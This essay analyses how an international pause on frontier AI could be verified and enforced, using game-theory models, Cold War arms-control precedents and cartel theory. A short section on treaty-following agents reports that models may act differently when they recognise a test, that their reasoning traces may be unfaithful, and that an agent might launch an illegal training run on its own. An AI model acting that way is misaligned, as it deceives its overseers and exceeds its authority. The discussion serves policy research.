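A might risk a secret breach because its leaders overrate their ability to hide it, or because new leaders want different things. If A valued a successful breakout at 5 instead of 3.2, with the other payoffs unchanged, B would need a 62.5 per cent chance of timely detection to deter A. B cannot observe this change in A's payoffs, and monitoring set for the old ones would no longer deter A.

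B could instead choose the highest chance of a successful breakout it is willing to accept, β, and monitor closely enough to stay below it. The requirement is then

m ≥ ln(1/β) / w

If β is 10 per cent and the window is 12 months, B needs about 0.19 findings a month, which is six times the deterrence threshold. This standard applies whatever A's motives are, but it requires that B be able to use its findings.

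In Gan's example, monitoring costs too much for the countries to make a breakout unlikely to succeed. Each country pays 27m for m findings a month, or about 0.86 at the deterrence threshold. Mutual restraint is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for more than about 0.056 findings a month. Even at that rate, a breakout attempted at the start of the pause would succeed 51 per cent of the time. Both countries would pay to reduce that to 10 per cent only if monitoring cost less than a third as much.

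Spending more than the minimum is worthwhile because it makes the agreement less sensitive to suspicion. At the threshold, A is indifferent between complying and cheating even when it is certain that B complies. Any doubt about B tips it towards cheating, since pausing alone is the worst outcome in the table. At the ceiling of 0.056 findings, the same payoffs imply that A would keep pausing unless it thought there was at least a 64 per cent chance that B had a covert project.

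In the model, a race remains possible no matter how much monitoring there is. If each country expects the other to advance, neither gains by pausing alone, so both advance, as expected. Gan's condition for cooperation therefore tells us when restraint can last, but not whether two governments that meet it would trust each other enough to start.

### Why the agreement weakens with age

Because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, a covert project that starts later catches up faster. The next table gives Gan's figures for the shrinking window and the monitoring needed for deterrence. The last column, calculated from those figures, shows what would happen if the two countries never increased their monitoring.

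| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Chance of timely detection if monitoring stays at its first-day level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 32% |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 28% |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 24% |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 20% |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 17% |

A treaty's initial detection standard can become useless even if no one changes or breaks it. A rule that inspectors must be able to find a covert project within a year would suit the start of the pause. But after 12 months of compliance, A could catch up in under nine months, possibly before inspectors found its project.

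The countries can respond by monitoring more closely, but only until the cost reaches what the agreement is worth to them. At that limit, monitoring produces 0.056 findings a month, and deterrence needs a window of at least 6.89 months. The window falls to that length in month 18.9, after which cooperation is no longer supportable in Gan's example. Either country could still keep to the pause the next day, but at the next review both would find that enough monitoring to deter a breach cost more than they gained by cooperating.

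That date comes sooner if B responds slowly. Cooperation can be sustained only until month 14.8 if B needs one month to restart its laboratories, and only until month 10.9 if it needs two. Each month of bureaucratic delay shortens the agreement by about four months.

Halving the cost of monitoring extends the date to month 31.8. By then the planned 36-month pause is so close to ending that B would restart on schedule before A could catch up, and the game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much as Gan assumes, the two countries cannot support an agreement even on the first day.

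They can also commit to matched safety research, in which the follower does as much as the leader and inspectors check that it does. In the underlying simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe over a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 per cent risk in his table of payoffs. Mutual restraint is then worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, so A has less to gain by cheating and both countries are willing to pay more for monitoring. Cooperation can then be sustained until month 25.5. Verifying the safety research would add to the cost of monitoring, but the commitment still helps as long as the increase is less than 27 per cent.

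The decline comes from growing compute, which doubles every six months in the main example. If it doubled every three months, the last supportable review would come in month 10.9. An agreement that kept new chips out of covert projects would slow the decline but might not stop it, because better algorithms could keep making A's hidden chips more productive.

### What the dates depend on

Gan presents month 18.9 as an illustrative result. He writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and he also chose the monitoring cost. That cost covers only resources and leaves out the danger that inspections expose military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman regard as the main obstacle to arms control. Counting that danger would lower the ceiling on monitoring and shorten the agreement.

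The argument also depends heavily on the claim that A wins by reaching B's frozen level. If A cheats from the first day in the same simulation and B waits out the full 36 months, A overtakes B. But B then restarts with all the chips it has accumulated and still becomes the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. If what matters is building that AI first, A has gained little. A's breakout is decisive only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance because A can use it to attack B's networks or coerce B before B recovers.

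How far behind A starts also matters. When Gan gives the follower more research capacity of its own and less diffusion, its initial catch-up time falls from 12 months to as little as 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. Deterring a follower with that much compute takes 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for at the baseline cost. If the two countries are also level in capability, a secret advance puts the cheat ahead immediately. An agreement is then possible only if winning takes more than a six-month lead. If it takes a 12-month lead, cooperation can be sustained until month 12.4.

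An unequal division of power can shorten the time an agreement lasts. If the leader would get 55 per cent of control in a race, Gan assumes it also gets 55 per cent under mutual restraint. The follower then gets less from cooperating, while a successful breakout is worth as much as before. As a result, the agreement can be sustained only until month 10.8, rather than month 18.9.

The threat to restart is the most fragile part of the argument. It works only if B prefers a dangerous race to letting A win. Under the payoffs in the table, B does prefer the race, by 1.0 to 0.6, but those payoffs are based on a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race. In the simulation behind the model, the chance is 80 per cent. At that level, B would rather not restart than double the number of countries racing. A can work this out, so no level of monitoring deters it.

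B's threat becomes credible after about six months of safety research, because the research makes a later race less deadly. At these levels of risk, cooperation can be sustained only between months 6.1 and 10.4. When Gan assumes a much safer world, where a race ends in catastrophe 28 per cent of the time, B's threat is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts about three days. Changing one uncertain input therefore moves the dates more than any policy he recommends. The direction of the effects is easier to believe than their size. In the model, shorter windows require more monitoring, and monitoring is pointless if nobody would carry out the threat.

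The model also leaves out repeated dealings between the two countries, which would probably help cooperation, and false alarms, which would probably hurt it.

### A simpler test of stability

Aarne and Petrie (2025) are more hopeful in *Part III* of their report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Under this proposed technology, a tamper-resistant processor on each AI chip would prove what the chip had computed or stop it from running prohibited work. In an appendix, they ask when two rival powers would stick to an agreement that relied on such chips.

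They set the value of cooperation to each country at 1. Winning an AI race is worth V, and losing it is worth 0. An uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe with probability c, which is also worth 0 to both sides. If it does not, the country that cheated first wins with probability q. Cheating is a mistake as long as

V × (1 − c) × q < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperation (V = 1.5) and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the agreement is stable as long as the first party to cheat would win less than 74 per cent of the time. Aarne and Petrie consider this plausible, because quick detection would leave the cheat with little more than an even chance of winning. The result is sensitive to V. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperation, the limit falls to 56 per cent, and the risk of catastrophe would have to be about a third to raise it back to 74 per cent.

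They add that cooperation is stable whatever the cheat's chance of winning if the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1/V, where V is the value a country places on winning. Their own condition gives a threshold of 1 − 1/V. If V is 4, the risk would have to exceed 75 per cent, not 25, so the mistake makes an agreement with a very ambitious rival look much safer than it is.

Aarne and Petrie's model has no separate terms for the probability of detection or the cost of monitoring, because q includes the effects of both. The model can be compared with Gan's if we assume that timely detection leads to an even race and that an undetected cheat always wins. The 74 per cent limit on q then corresponds to a 52 per cent chance of timely detection, against 32 per cent in Gan's example. Both results follow from the simple rule, since a cheat that B catches in time loses about twice what it stood to gain in Gan's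 example, but slightly less than it stood to gain in Aarne and Petrie's.

In each of the models, detection can deter without being close to certain, and its speed matters as much as its accuracy. The models differ on how the danger of the race affects the agreement. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a deadlier race always makes the agreement more stable, because they assume that the victim of a breach will retaliate. They also treat defeat by a rival as no better than extinction, which leaves the victim nothing to lose. They concede that real governments would probably rather be conquered than destroyed. A victim with that preference may wait instead of retaliating, so their model then has the same problem as Gan's restart threat.

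Speed of response also explains why they generally favour chips that report what they do over chips that block forbidden work. If A learns to unlock its chips, B's chips stay locked until B finds a way to unlock them too, which gives A more time to build a lead. Chips that only report would let B resume work as soon as it learned of the breach. But both sides would then keep large amounts of compute ready for a race, so such an agreement could collapse very quickly.

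Aarne and Petrie assume that any detected defection ends the agreement and starts that race, and Gan's restart has the same effect within the single round of decisions he models. But real breaches can range from refusing one inspection, to letting a few researchers study how to defeat the chips, to training a forbidden model inside a mountain. If B can respond only by ending the agreement, it may ignore small breaches because a race would harm it far more. A could then cheat in small steps. A mild penalty that A expects B to impose may deter minor breaches better than a ruinous one that A doubts B would choose.

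## Protection that does not depend on detection

In Gan's example, the cheapest monitoring that deters A would still catch only about a third of breakouts in time. If A miscalculates and cheats anyway, B's safety depends on what B arranged beforehand, such as limits on how much anyone could achieve in secret and the means to recover. Both sides can also build some of the rules into their technology, or agree to rely on each other only for a set time.

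### Safety margins

An agreement has a safety margin if the largest breach likely to escape notice would still be too small to be decisive. American officials used this idea to defend the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In a speech a week after the signing, Paul Nitze, President Reagan's adviser on arms control, said he wanted to be sure that the Soviets had not exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way", and to detect any such violation in time to respond. The administration called this standard "effective verification". The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988) includes Nitze's speech.

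Nitze conceded that the Soviets might hide a missile. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, offered hope of ruling that out, and the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same right on American soil. But Nitze argued that a hidden missile would be little use, because the Soviets could not test it, train troops to operate it or maintain its bases without being noticed. During the hearings, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci made the same point about testing. His predecessor, Caspar Weinberger, testified that he did not know whether the Soviets had extra missiles and that nobody had claimed verification was perfect.

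Officials disagreed about how many missiles might be hidden. The Soviets declared 650 SS-20s, their main missile of this type, while a newspaper reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated 1,000 to 1,200. Senator Jesse Helms accused the Soviets of concealing between 165 and 300. Each SS-20 carried three warheads, so 300 would have carried 900, more than half of the 1,667 Soviet warheads that Senate staff estimated the treaty would remove from front-line service. A breach of this size was tolerable only if hidden missiles became unreliable or if NATO's other forces could make up for them. Nitze noted that NATO would keep about 4,000 nuclear warheads in Europe.

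Critics of arms control disputed that secret gains were harmless. Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argues that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant, and cites the SS-25 missile. But the United States knew about the SS-25, so the example does not show how much advantage an undetected missile would give. A margin of this kind also has to be maintained. Regular INF inspections ended in May 2001 under the treaty's own terms, and The Foreign Service Journal (2020) says this left the treaty vulnerable to violation.

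Nitze's argument works less well for AI, because A can test a model inside the hillside without launching anything. The margin has to come from A being unable to hide enough computing. Suppose a decisive model takes 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods (an invented figure) and inspectors miss 100,000 H100s (a number within the MIRI researcher's guess). At 40 per cent efficiency, the hidden chips would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, roughly an eighth of what A needs. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, that margin disappears within two years.

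A single discovery could remove the margin faster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. Another improvement of that size would use up nearly the whole margin at once without B knowing.

Lowering the legal ceiling on training stops everyone earlier. A would still have its hidden chips, but it would have further to go before its models became dangerous. Nobody knows how much training that takes, so Scher and colleagues chose a ceiling slightly below the training compute of recent models such as DeepSeek-R1. The drawback is that A's secret models would soon surpass anything B could legally train. The draft reduces this problem by letting everyone keep using existing models, some of which took far more computing to train than the ceiling allows.

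### Removing chips or keeping them

Under MIRI's draft, most AI chips would stay in use in monitored data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could defy the agreement and start training on these chips, leaving the others little time to stop it. If the parties instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, they think a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Removing only the chips would gain much less time, because a country with working factories could replace them. A shortage of buildings would not delay the country for long either, since *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took around four months.

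The draft lets the chips remain so that people can keep using today's AI, which also makes governments more likely to accept the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect strong verification, backed by a willingness to enforce the rules, to be enough. They admit they may not have found the best balance, and that the plan relies on AI progress continuing to need a lot of computing.

Destroying chips protects B well against an open breakout by A but badly against a covert one. It could even backfire, because inspectors can destroy only the chips they know about. If A has 500,000 hidden chips and the world has 20 million monitored ones, A's hidden chips are about 2.5 per cent of the total. Once the monitored chips are destroyed, A may have the largest stock anywhere, and B would have no chips to catch up with.

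Keeping the chips helps B respond, but A has monitored chips too. A could develop better methods in the hillside, then expel the inspectors from its declared data centres and use those methods there at full scale. B would see the expulsion immediately but might not know how much A had prepared. Switching most chips off without destroying them is a compromise. It stops A from using them while inspectors are present, but B would need some time to restart its own.

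### The safeguards of 1963

A hedge is a precaution that an agreement permits and that protects a party if another cheats undetected. The United States adopted several hedges when it joined the Limited Test Ban Treaty. As the Nuclear Museum's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016) explains, the treaty prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in outer space but permits them underground.

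Senators had reason to worry that the United States would be caught unprepared. It and the Soviet Union had observed an informal moratorium on testing from late 1958 until the Soviets broke it on 1 September 1961, after long preparations. In the debate recorded in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, said the United States had kept its weapons laboratories efficient and enlarged their staffs during the moratorium, and had resumed its own tests two weeks after the Soviets did.

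Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, promised to keep the country just as ready under the treaty. Four of his assurances were hedges against a Soviet breach:

- The United States would continue testing underground.
- It would stay ready to resume the prohibited tests.
- It would improve its ability to detect violations.
- It would maintain strong weapons laboratories.

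He also promised to keep strategic forces that could destroy any aggressor even after a surprise attack. With those forces in place, a secret Soviet test was unlikely to be decisive. These were promises to the Senate, not terms of the treaty, and the Soviet Union had no say in them.

The safeguards helped make the treaty acceptable to people who did not trust the Soviet Union. Senator Vance Hartke told his colleagues that they had to expect the Soviets to break the treaty. He supported it anyway, and pointed to Kennedy's assurance that the United States would remain ready to test.

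But the hedges also helped keep the arms race going within the treaty's rules. Underground testing increased after the treaty, according to Gerber's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2023). The National Security Archive argues that the treaty even helped the superpowers develop nuclear weapons, because it made underground tests routine. The two countries did stop testing in the atmosphere, so the hedges did not destroy the restraint they were meant to protect.

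### Hedges in an AI agreement

The closest AI equivalent would be laboratories that can resume work quickly. In Gan's model, this readiness helps the agreement last longer, but it is hard to preserve. Nuclear weapons laboratories could practise underground, but MIRI's draft restricts AI research as well as large training runs. Under MIRI's plan, a company like OpenAI would build products from existing models, and its researchers might leave or lose their skills. B could give them permitted work on specialised models or on matched safety research, but some of what they learned would be just as useful in a breakout.

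B can also prepare for what A might do with a stronger model, for instance by fixing weaknesses in its own computer networks or stockpiling medical supplies against an engineered disease. Scher and colleagues doubt that defences are enough. Some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may always be cheaper than the defence against them. Even where defences eventually become adequate, AI may be able to attack critical systems before anyone has finished securing them. A superintelligence might also invent weapons that no one had prepared for.

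That is a strong argument against relying on defences while AI development continues unchecked. Defences are easier to rely on under a restraint agreement, because they only need to keep a covert project's early models from being decisive until B can respond. Aarne and Petrie add that actors with more computing power can use their own AI to build better countermeasures. During a pause, B could use only existing models for this, so its advantage would shrink as A's secret models improved.

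All of these hedges require B to guess how far a covert project could have got, and that guess becomes less reliable with each year of the pause. The MIRI researcher who guessed at the number of hidden chips discusses a possible remedy, in which international authorities would run a closely supervised "shadow" AI project with only as many chips as they thought a covert one might have. Its progress would suggest how strong A's secret models could be, and so how much of the safety margin was left.

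He has mixed feelings about the idea. It resembles paying someone to break into your own computers to find their weak points, but careful governments might build a dangerous system while chasing a rival project that does not exist. He points out that if international supervision were enough to make such work safe, the ban would hardly be needed. He leaves the question to the negotiators.

The shadow project could also lead its sponsors to underestimate A, whose researchers might have a better idea or more chips than the authorities assumed. If A stole the shadow model, it would gain the results of a training run without having to hide one.

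### Chips that enforce the rules

The tamper-resistant processors that Aarne and Petrie propose could enforce an agreement in two ways. Every chip could follow the same fixed rules, such as not taking part in a training run above the ceiling. Or each chip could need a licence that an authority must keep renewing, and shut down if the licence expires. If A moved licensed chips into the hillside, they would stop working when their licences expired, even if B never noticed they were gone, unless A defeated the licence check or tricked the authority into renewing the licences.

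Licences also give a lot of power to whoever renews them. In a trade dispute, B might threaten to shut down the chips that A's banks and hospitals use. A might therefore accept fixed rules but reject licences that B controls.

Aarne and Petrie do not assume the chips would be tamper-proof, at least at first. They want a register of chips, random inspections for signs of tampering, and monitoring of the factories. Rival blocs that distrust each other's designs could each supply a processor for the same device, which would lock if the two disagreed. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If A slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. With 10,000, the sample would almost certainly include one, although the inspectors would still have to recognise the flaw.

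Sampling is therefore much better at preventing a large secret training run than at protecting a single device. A could need thousands of compromised chips to train a frontier model, but perhaps only one to steal a finished model from the system.

The scheme offers less protection against chips made before it began. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of these chips and hope that owners could have some refitted. They concede that nobody could rule out secret government data centres. If A filled the hillside with undeclared older chips, licensing could not stop them from running.

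### Agents that refuse orders

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a similar safeguard for AI agents. Before acting, an agent would look for treaty provisions that its task might breach and interpret them, consulting the rulings of an arbitral body if necessary. It would refuse the task if the risk of a breach was above an agreed level.

Such agents could restore a check that automation removes. A's human engineers might object to working on a covert project or tell someone about it. Agents loyal only to A's government would be less likely to object on moral grounds, and the threat of foreign sanctions or prosecution would not deter them. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which machine agents carried out requests to cheat far more often than people did.

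Some evidence suggests that AI can do the legal work. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in a leading international law competition. Judges gave them average to superior scores, praising their organisation and clarity but finding the legal analysis weak. It is unclear whether training can make agents follow a treaty reliably. Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, and their written reasoning may not reflect how they reached their answer. B therefore could not establish that A's agents were obeying the treaty just by reading their explanations.

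B would also have to verify that A was still using the approved agents with the approved treaty text. If the rules covered only some departments, A could give prohibited work to another department's agents. It could also use an unrestricted model or human researchers. The proposal is therefore more useful against breaches that A's leaders did not order, such as an agent starting an illegal training run because it predicted that they would approve.

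### Fixed terms and scheduled reviews

If one party hides a breach, the other may keep to the agreement for years because it wrongly believes that both are complying. A fixed term limits how long this can continue without a new decision. Finke recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could withdraw earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it.

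Under a five-year term, if A starts training in month 3 and B never finds out, B may hold back for another 57 months, almost five times the initial 12-month response window in Gan's main example. With a one-year term, B would first decide whether to renew nine months after the breach, while it could still respond. Both sides could keep Finke's five-year term for the agreement as a whole and add yearly reviews at which each had to renew its participation.

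A review protects B only if B might refuse to renew. Under Gan's payoffs, with the minimum monitoring that deters A at the start of the pause, B should renew as long as it puts the chance that A is cheating below about 36 per cent. That monitoring costs B 0.86. Before that cost, renewal is worth 2.5 to B if A is honest and about 0.73 on average if A is cheating, because B finds out in time about a third of the time. Refusing to renew leads to a race worth 1.0 to B. If B starts out thinking that A is as likely to cheat as not, it needs evidence of compliance before it can renew.

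Fixed terms also have drawbacks. Finke warns that AI developers who expect an agreement to lapse may spend its last months preparing to expand, and that lobbyists can concentrate on the renewal date. More frequent reviews would give lobbyists more dates to target. The treaties in Finke's survey show that long commitments are possible. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) ran for 15 years and could be extended five years at a time, while the treaty limiting anti-missile defences had no end date. But training algorithms have recently become three times as effective every year, and missiles and radars do not improve that fast.

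### When a hedge looks like preparation for a breach

One party may see another's precautions as preparations to cheat. A laboratory that can restart within a week could also be the first to break the agreement. Fulbright praised American weapons laboratories for staying ready during the nuclear test moratorium, but described the Soviet tests that ended it as the result of long preparation. The two may have looked much alike from the outside.

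Such suspicion does less damage when the parties monitor each other closely, as in Gan's example. So B can more safely keep a laboratory ready if inspectors can show A what the laboratory is doing.

The 1963 safeguards kept laboratories prepared for atmospheric tests, but an actual test would have been hard to hide. With AI, however, B could move from preparation to a prohibited training run inside the same building. B would therefore have to declare its hedges in more detail than the United States did, and let A check them.

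| Hedge | What inspectors could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Chips kept for a restart | Their number and location, and whether they are off | How quickly B could put them to use |
| Research teams | Their members and approved projects | What they discover in private |
| Defences | Security upgrades and medical stockpiles | Whether the same research also helps an attacker |
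| Shadow project | Its chips, code and results, if both sides supervise it | Whether either side has copied the model |

Defences are the easiest of these to declare, because B can show that it has secured a power grid without revealing the remaining weaknesses to A. They also do little to help B train a prohibited model. Research teams are the hardest to check, since nobody can inspect what a scientist has thought of but not written down. If the agreement requires every chip to be declared, a secret reserve of chips is a breach rather than a hedge, even if B intends to use it only after A cheats.

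## Reciprocal responses when the evidence is uncertain

Hedges limit what A can gain while B suspects nothing. Once B sees something suspicious, it has to choose a response, usually before it can be sure that A has cheated. Under a policy of reciprocity, B keeps the agreement only as long as A seems to.

Game theorists study reciprocity with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by cheating, no matter what the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Gan's payoffs have this form. Two countries that play only once will both race. If they play every quarter, A puts its future payoffs at risk by cheating, because B can respond in the next quarter.

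Suppose cooperation is worth c a quarter to each country, racing is worth 0, and cheating brings a one-time extra gain of g. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a country gives to a benefit next quarter relative to the same benefit now. B's harshest policy is the grim trigger, under which it cooperates until A cheats and then never again. If B always notices cheating, A loses future cooperation worth δc/(1 − δ) when it cheats, so it complies as long as g is smaller than that loss. With c = 1 and δ = 0.98, the loss is 49, so B could deter a gain worth 12 years of cooperation. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) gives a general version of this result. If both players learn for certain after each round whether anyone broke their contract, the grim trigger can keep them to it indefinitely, provided they are patient enough.

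The game must also have no known last round. If both countries know that their pause ends for good after quarter 12, nothing deters cheating in quarter 12. Both can foresee this, so the threat to retaliate for cheating in quarter 11 is empty too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter. Reciprocity can therefore work under a fixed term only if the parties have a real prospect of renewing it.

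### Mistakes and retaliation

B sees only signs of what A does, and the power use near the hillside may come from a smelter. Under the grim trigger, if B mistook this for a breach, the agreement would end. In *Test-then-Punish* (2026), players run a statistical test on the evidence as it comes in and start punishing once a breach looks likely enough. They will sometimes punish an innocent party and sometimes miss a guilty one. Requiring stronger evidence makes the first error less common but the second more common.

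Suppose an alarm sounds in 20 per cent of the quarters in which A cheats and in 2 per cent of those in which it doesn't. If B responds to a single alarm, it has a 59 per cent chance of reacting within a year if A cheats throughout, and an 8 per cent chance of reacting by mistake if A complies all year. If B waits for a second alarm within the year, the chance of a mistaken reaction falls to 0.2 per cent, but the chance of reacting to a real breach also falls, to 18 per cent. These figures assume that each quarter's alarm is independent of the last. A smelter that looks like a data centre in March will still look like one in June, so two alarms from the same substation may be hardly better evidence of cheating than one.

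The best-known milder policy is tit-for-tat, in which each side does whatever the other did last time. It punishes a single breach only once. But if B wrongly concludes that A breached the agreement in one quarter, B races in the next. A then races in the quarter after that, when B has gone back to cooperating, and B races again in response. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) quotes a warning about this "long echo of alternating retaliations", a phrase from the political scientist Robert Axelrod.

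If two sides follow strict tit-for-tat, each has a 2 per cent chance per quarter of wrongly seeing a breach, and neither ever overlooks open racing, they will cooperate for about 25 quarters on average before the first mistake. They then take turns retaliating for about another 50 quarters, until a further mistake sets both racing at once. After that, the rule keeps both racing indefinitely.

To be more forgiving, B could ignore an apparent breach one time in three. If A did the same, an echo would end after two retaliations on average, but A would also escape punishment for a third of the breaches B noticed. Or B could respond only to two bad quarters in a row, but then A could safely cheat every other quarter.

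A state in an arms race can respond partially to its rival, because it chooses how many weapons to build as well as whether to build any. George Downs and David Rocke simulated such races in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*. One of their strategies, cautious reciprocity, is to answer a cooperative gesture with a smaller one. If both sides have been adding 10 missiles a turn and A adds only 4, B adds 7. B risks less if the gesture was a trick than it would by matching A's cut in full, but the race also slows down less. Downs and Rocke allowed for bias in how a state perceives its rival, and they note that a larger bias would make this kind of bargaining almost impossible.

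Downs, Rocke and Siverson, in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, list imperfect intelligence and problems of control among the sources of uncertainty. A company that trained a forbidden model without its government's knowledge would create a problem of control. B might then read the evidence correctly and still punish a government that had kept its word.

### Price wars without a cheat

The two countries can avoid the echo by both suspending cooperation for a set time and then resuming it together. Neither treats the other's conduct during the suspension as a new offence. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out how such a rule could sustain a cartel.

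The firms in the cartel agree to produce little so that the price stays high. No firm can see how much the others produce. They can all see the market price, but it falls when demand is weak as well as when a firm overproduces. They therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, a price war begins, in which every firm produces as much as it would without a cartel. After a fixed period, they all return to their restricted output. A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely. The cartel holds if this added risk offsets the extra profit for every firm.

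In this equilibrium, every firm knows that nobody cheats, so when the price falls, they all know that demand was weak. They fight the price war anyway, because if they let the drop pass, overproducing would carry no risk and the cartel would fall apart. Green and Porter give an example in which the price drops below the trigger in 2.5 per cent of normal weeks and each war lasts ten weeks, which makes about one war a year. These numbers are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. On this theory, the price wars kept that cartel going, though an observer might have taken them for repeated collapses.

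The cartel also does best if it doesn't aim for the full monopoly profit. If the firms produce a little more in normal times, they are less tempted to cheat, so their price wars can be rarer or shorter.

Economists have since applied the theory to governments, and Bown (2002) lists several studies that use it to explain how countries enforce limits on each other's tariffs. It is harder to imagine governments behaving this way over AI. If B thought there was a 10 per cent chance that A was cheating this quarter, an alarm like the one described above would raise that to 53 per cent. If B started at 1 per cent, the alarm would raise it only to 9 per cent. B's leaders would then have to reopen a dangerous race with a country they believed to be innocent, just to keep the rule credible.

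### How long a suspension should last

A simple model shows what B gets for this. Let p be the chance of an alarm in a quarter when A cheats and q the chance when it doesn't. Each alarm suspends cooperation for T quarters, during which both countries race and get 0. A compliant country gets c this quarter. In the next, it either cooperates again or, with probability q, begins a suspension. The agreement is therefore worth

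V = c / [1 − δ(1 − q) − qδ^(T+1)]

One suspension costs a country (δ − δ^(T+1))V. Cheating raises the chance of a suspension by p − q, so A complies as long as

g ≤ (p − q)(δ − δ^(T+1))V

The table uses the invented values c = 1, p = 0.20, q = 0.02 and δ = 0.98. The value of p is fairly favorable to B, since the three detection methods in the earlier example would give a p of only about 0.12.

| Length of suspension | Value of the agreement (V) | Largest gain deterred | Share of quarters suspended if nobody cheats |
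|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 49.0 | 0.17 | 2% |
| 4 quarters | 46.5 | 0.64 | 7% |
| 20 quarters | 37.7 | 2.2 | 29% |
| Permanent | 25.3 | 4.5 | All, after the first alarm |

Without false alarms, the agreement would be worth 50. If the suspension lasts five years instead of one, B can deter breaches that offer more than three times the gain. But the longer suspension also reduces the agreement's value to both countries by nearly a fifth, even if neither ever cheats. The parties should therefore choose the shortest suspension that deters the breaches they fear, and add some time in case they have misjudged A.

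Noisy evidence weakens the harshest policy, permanent suspension, the most. With perfect evidence, it deterred breaches with gains of up to 49. Here that limit is less than a tenth as high, and it would fall by about another half at the earlier example's detection rate.

The rule also determines whether the agreement survives false alarms. If the first alarm ends it, an agreement between two honest countries lasts 50 quarters on average, or twelve and a half years, and a third of such agreements would end within five years. If an alarm leads only to a temporary suspension, alarms come just as often, but cooperation resumes after each one. Real suspensions might not end on time, because laboratories that have restarted will lobby to keep going. But even if one in four became permanent, the countries would still get 200 quarters of cooperation on average.

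More monitoring can make an agreement more likely to end over a false alarm. Suppose five independent systems each have a 2 per cent chance of raising a false alarm each quarter. If an alarm from any one of them is enough to end the agreement, it will last only about ten quarters on average. The parties could let a single alarm trigger an inspection and suspend the agreement only if the inspection fails to explain the alarm, though this would slow their response.

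### Why demanding agreements need heavier penalties

Downs and colleagues use a similar model to ask how much a treaty can require. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. If they agree to cut them by 5 per cent, the threat of suspending the treaty for two periods is enough to deter cheating. Larger cuts need longer suspensions, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even the threat of permanent suspension cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

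The penalty only has to make the violator lose at least as much as it gained. It need not resemble the breach or match the harm the breach did. With the alarm rates in the table, though, cheating raises the chance of a suspension by only 18 percentage points, so A's loss from each suspension must be about five and a half times its gain from cheating.

This helps explain a disagreement about how states behave. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued that states mostly keep their treaties without any threat of punishment. They attributed most violations to vague wording, limited capacity or changed circumstances, and argued that governments should treat violations as problems to solve together. Downs and colleagues agree that compliance is generally good, but they think this is because most treaties require little that states would not have done anyway. For example, SALT II, the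 Soviet-American arms agreement of 1979, let the number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 per cent.

If most alarms come from honest mistakes, B can avoid many needless suspensions by talking to A first. But a pause in AI development would require far more of A than SALT II required of the Soviet Union, so the good record of undemanding treaties is weak evidence that A would comply without a penalty. The cartel's solution also applies here. A looser ceiling on training would leave more danger in place, but A would be less tempted to break it, and shorter suspensions would be enough to protect it.

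### When one breach can decide the contest

In the suspension model, cheating gives A a one-time gain of g and no lasting advantage. But a covert AI project would leave A with better algorithms, experienced staff and perhaps a finished model, so A would start ahead if B suspended the agreement and both countries raced. If that head start made each suspended quarter worth 0.5 to A instead of 0, a four-quarter suspension would deter gains only up to about 0.26, compared with 0.64 in the table. The longer A had worked in secret, the less it would mind B's response, and the more B might hesitate to start a race it was likely to lose.

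A further difficulty is that B's evidence may be private, such as a report from a spy. Green and Porter's firms, by contrast, all watch the same price, so they all know when a price war begins and when it should end. If B restarts its laboratories and refuses to explain why, an innocent A sees only that B has broken the agreement, and the two return to alternating retaliation. B could also invent a secret report when it wanted to race, or suppress a real one to avoid a suspension that would hurt it. An agreement can reduce this problem by listing in advance the shared readings that count as an alarm, but B would then have no agreed response to evidence that only its spies have.

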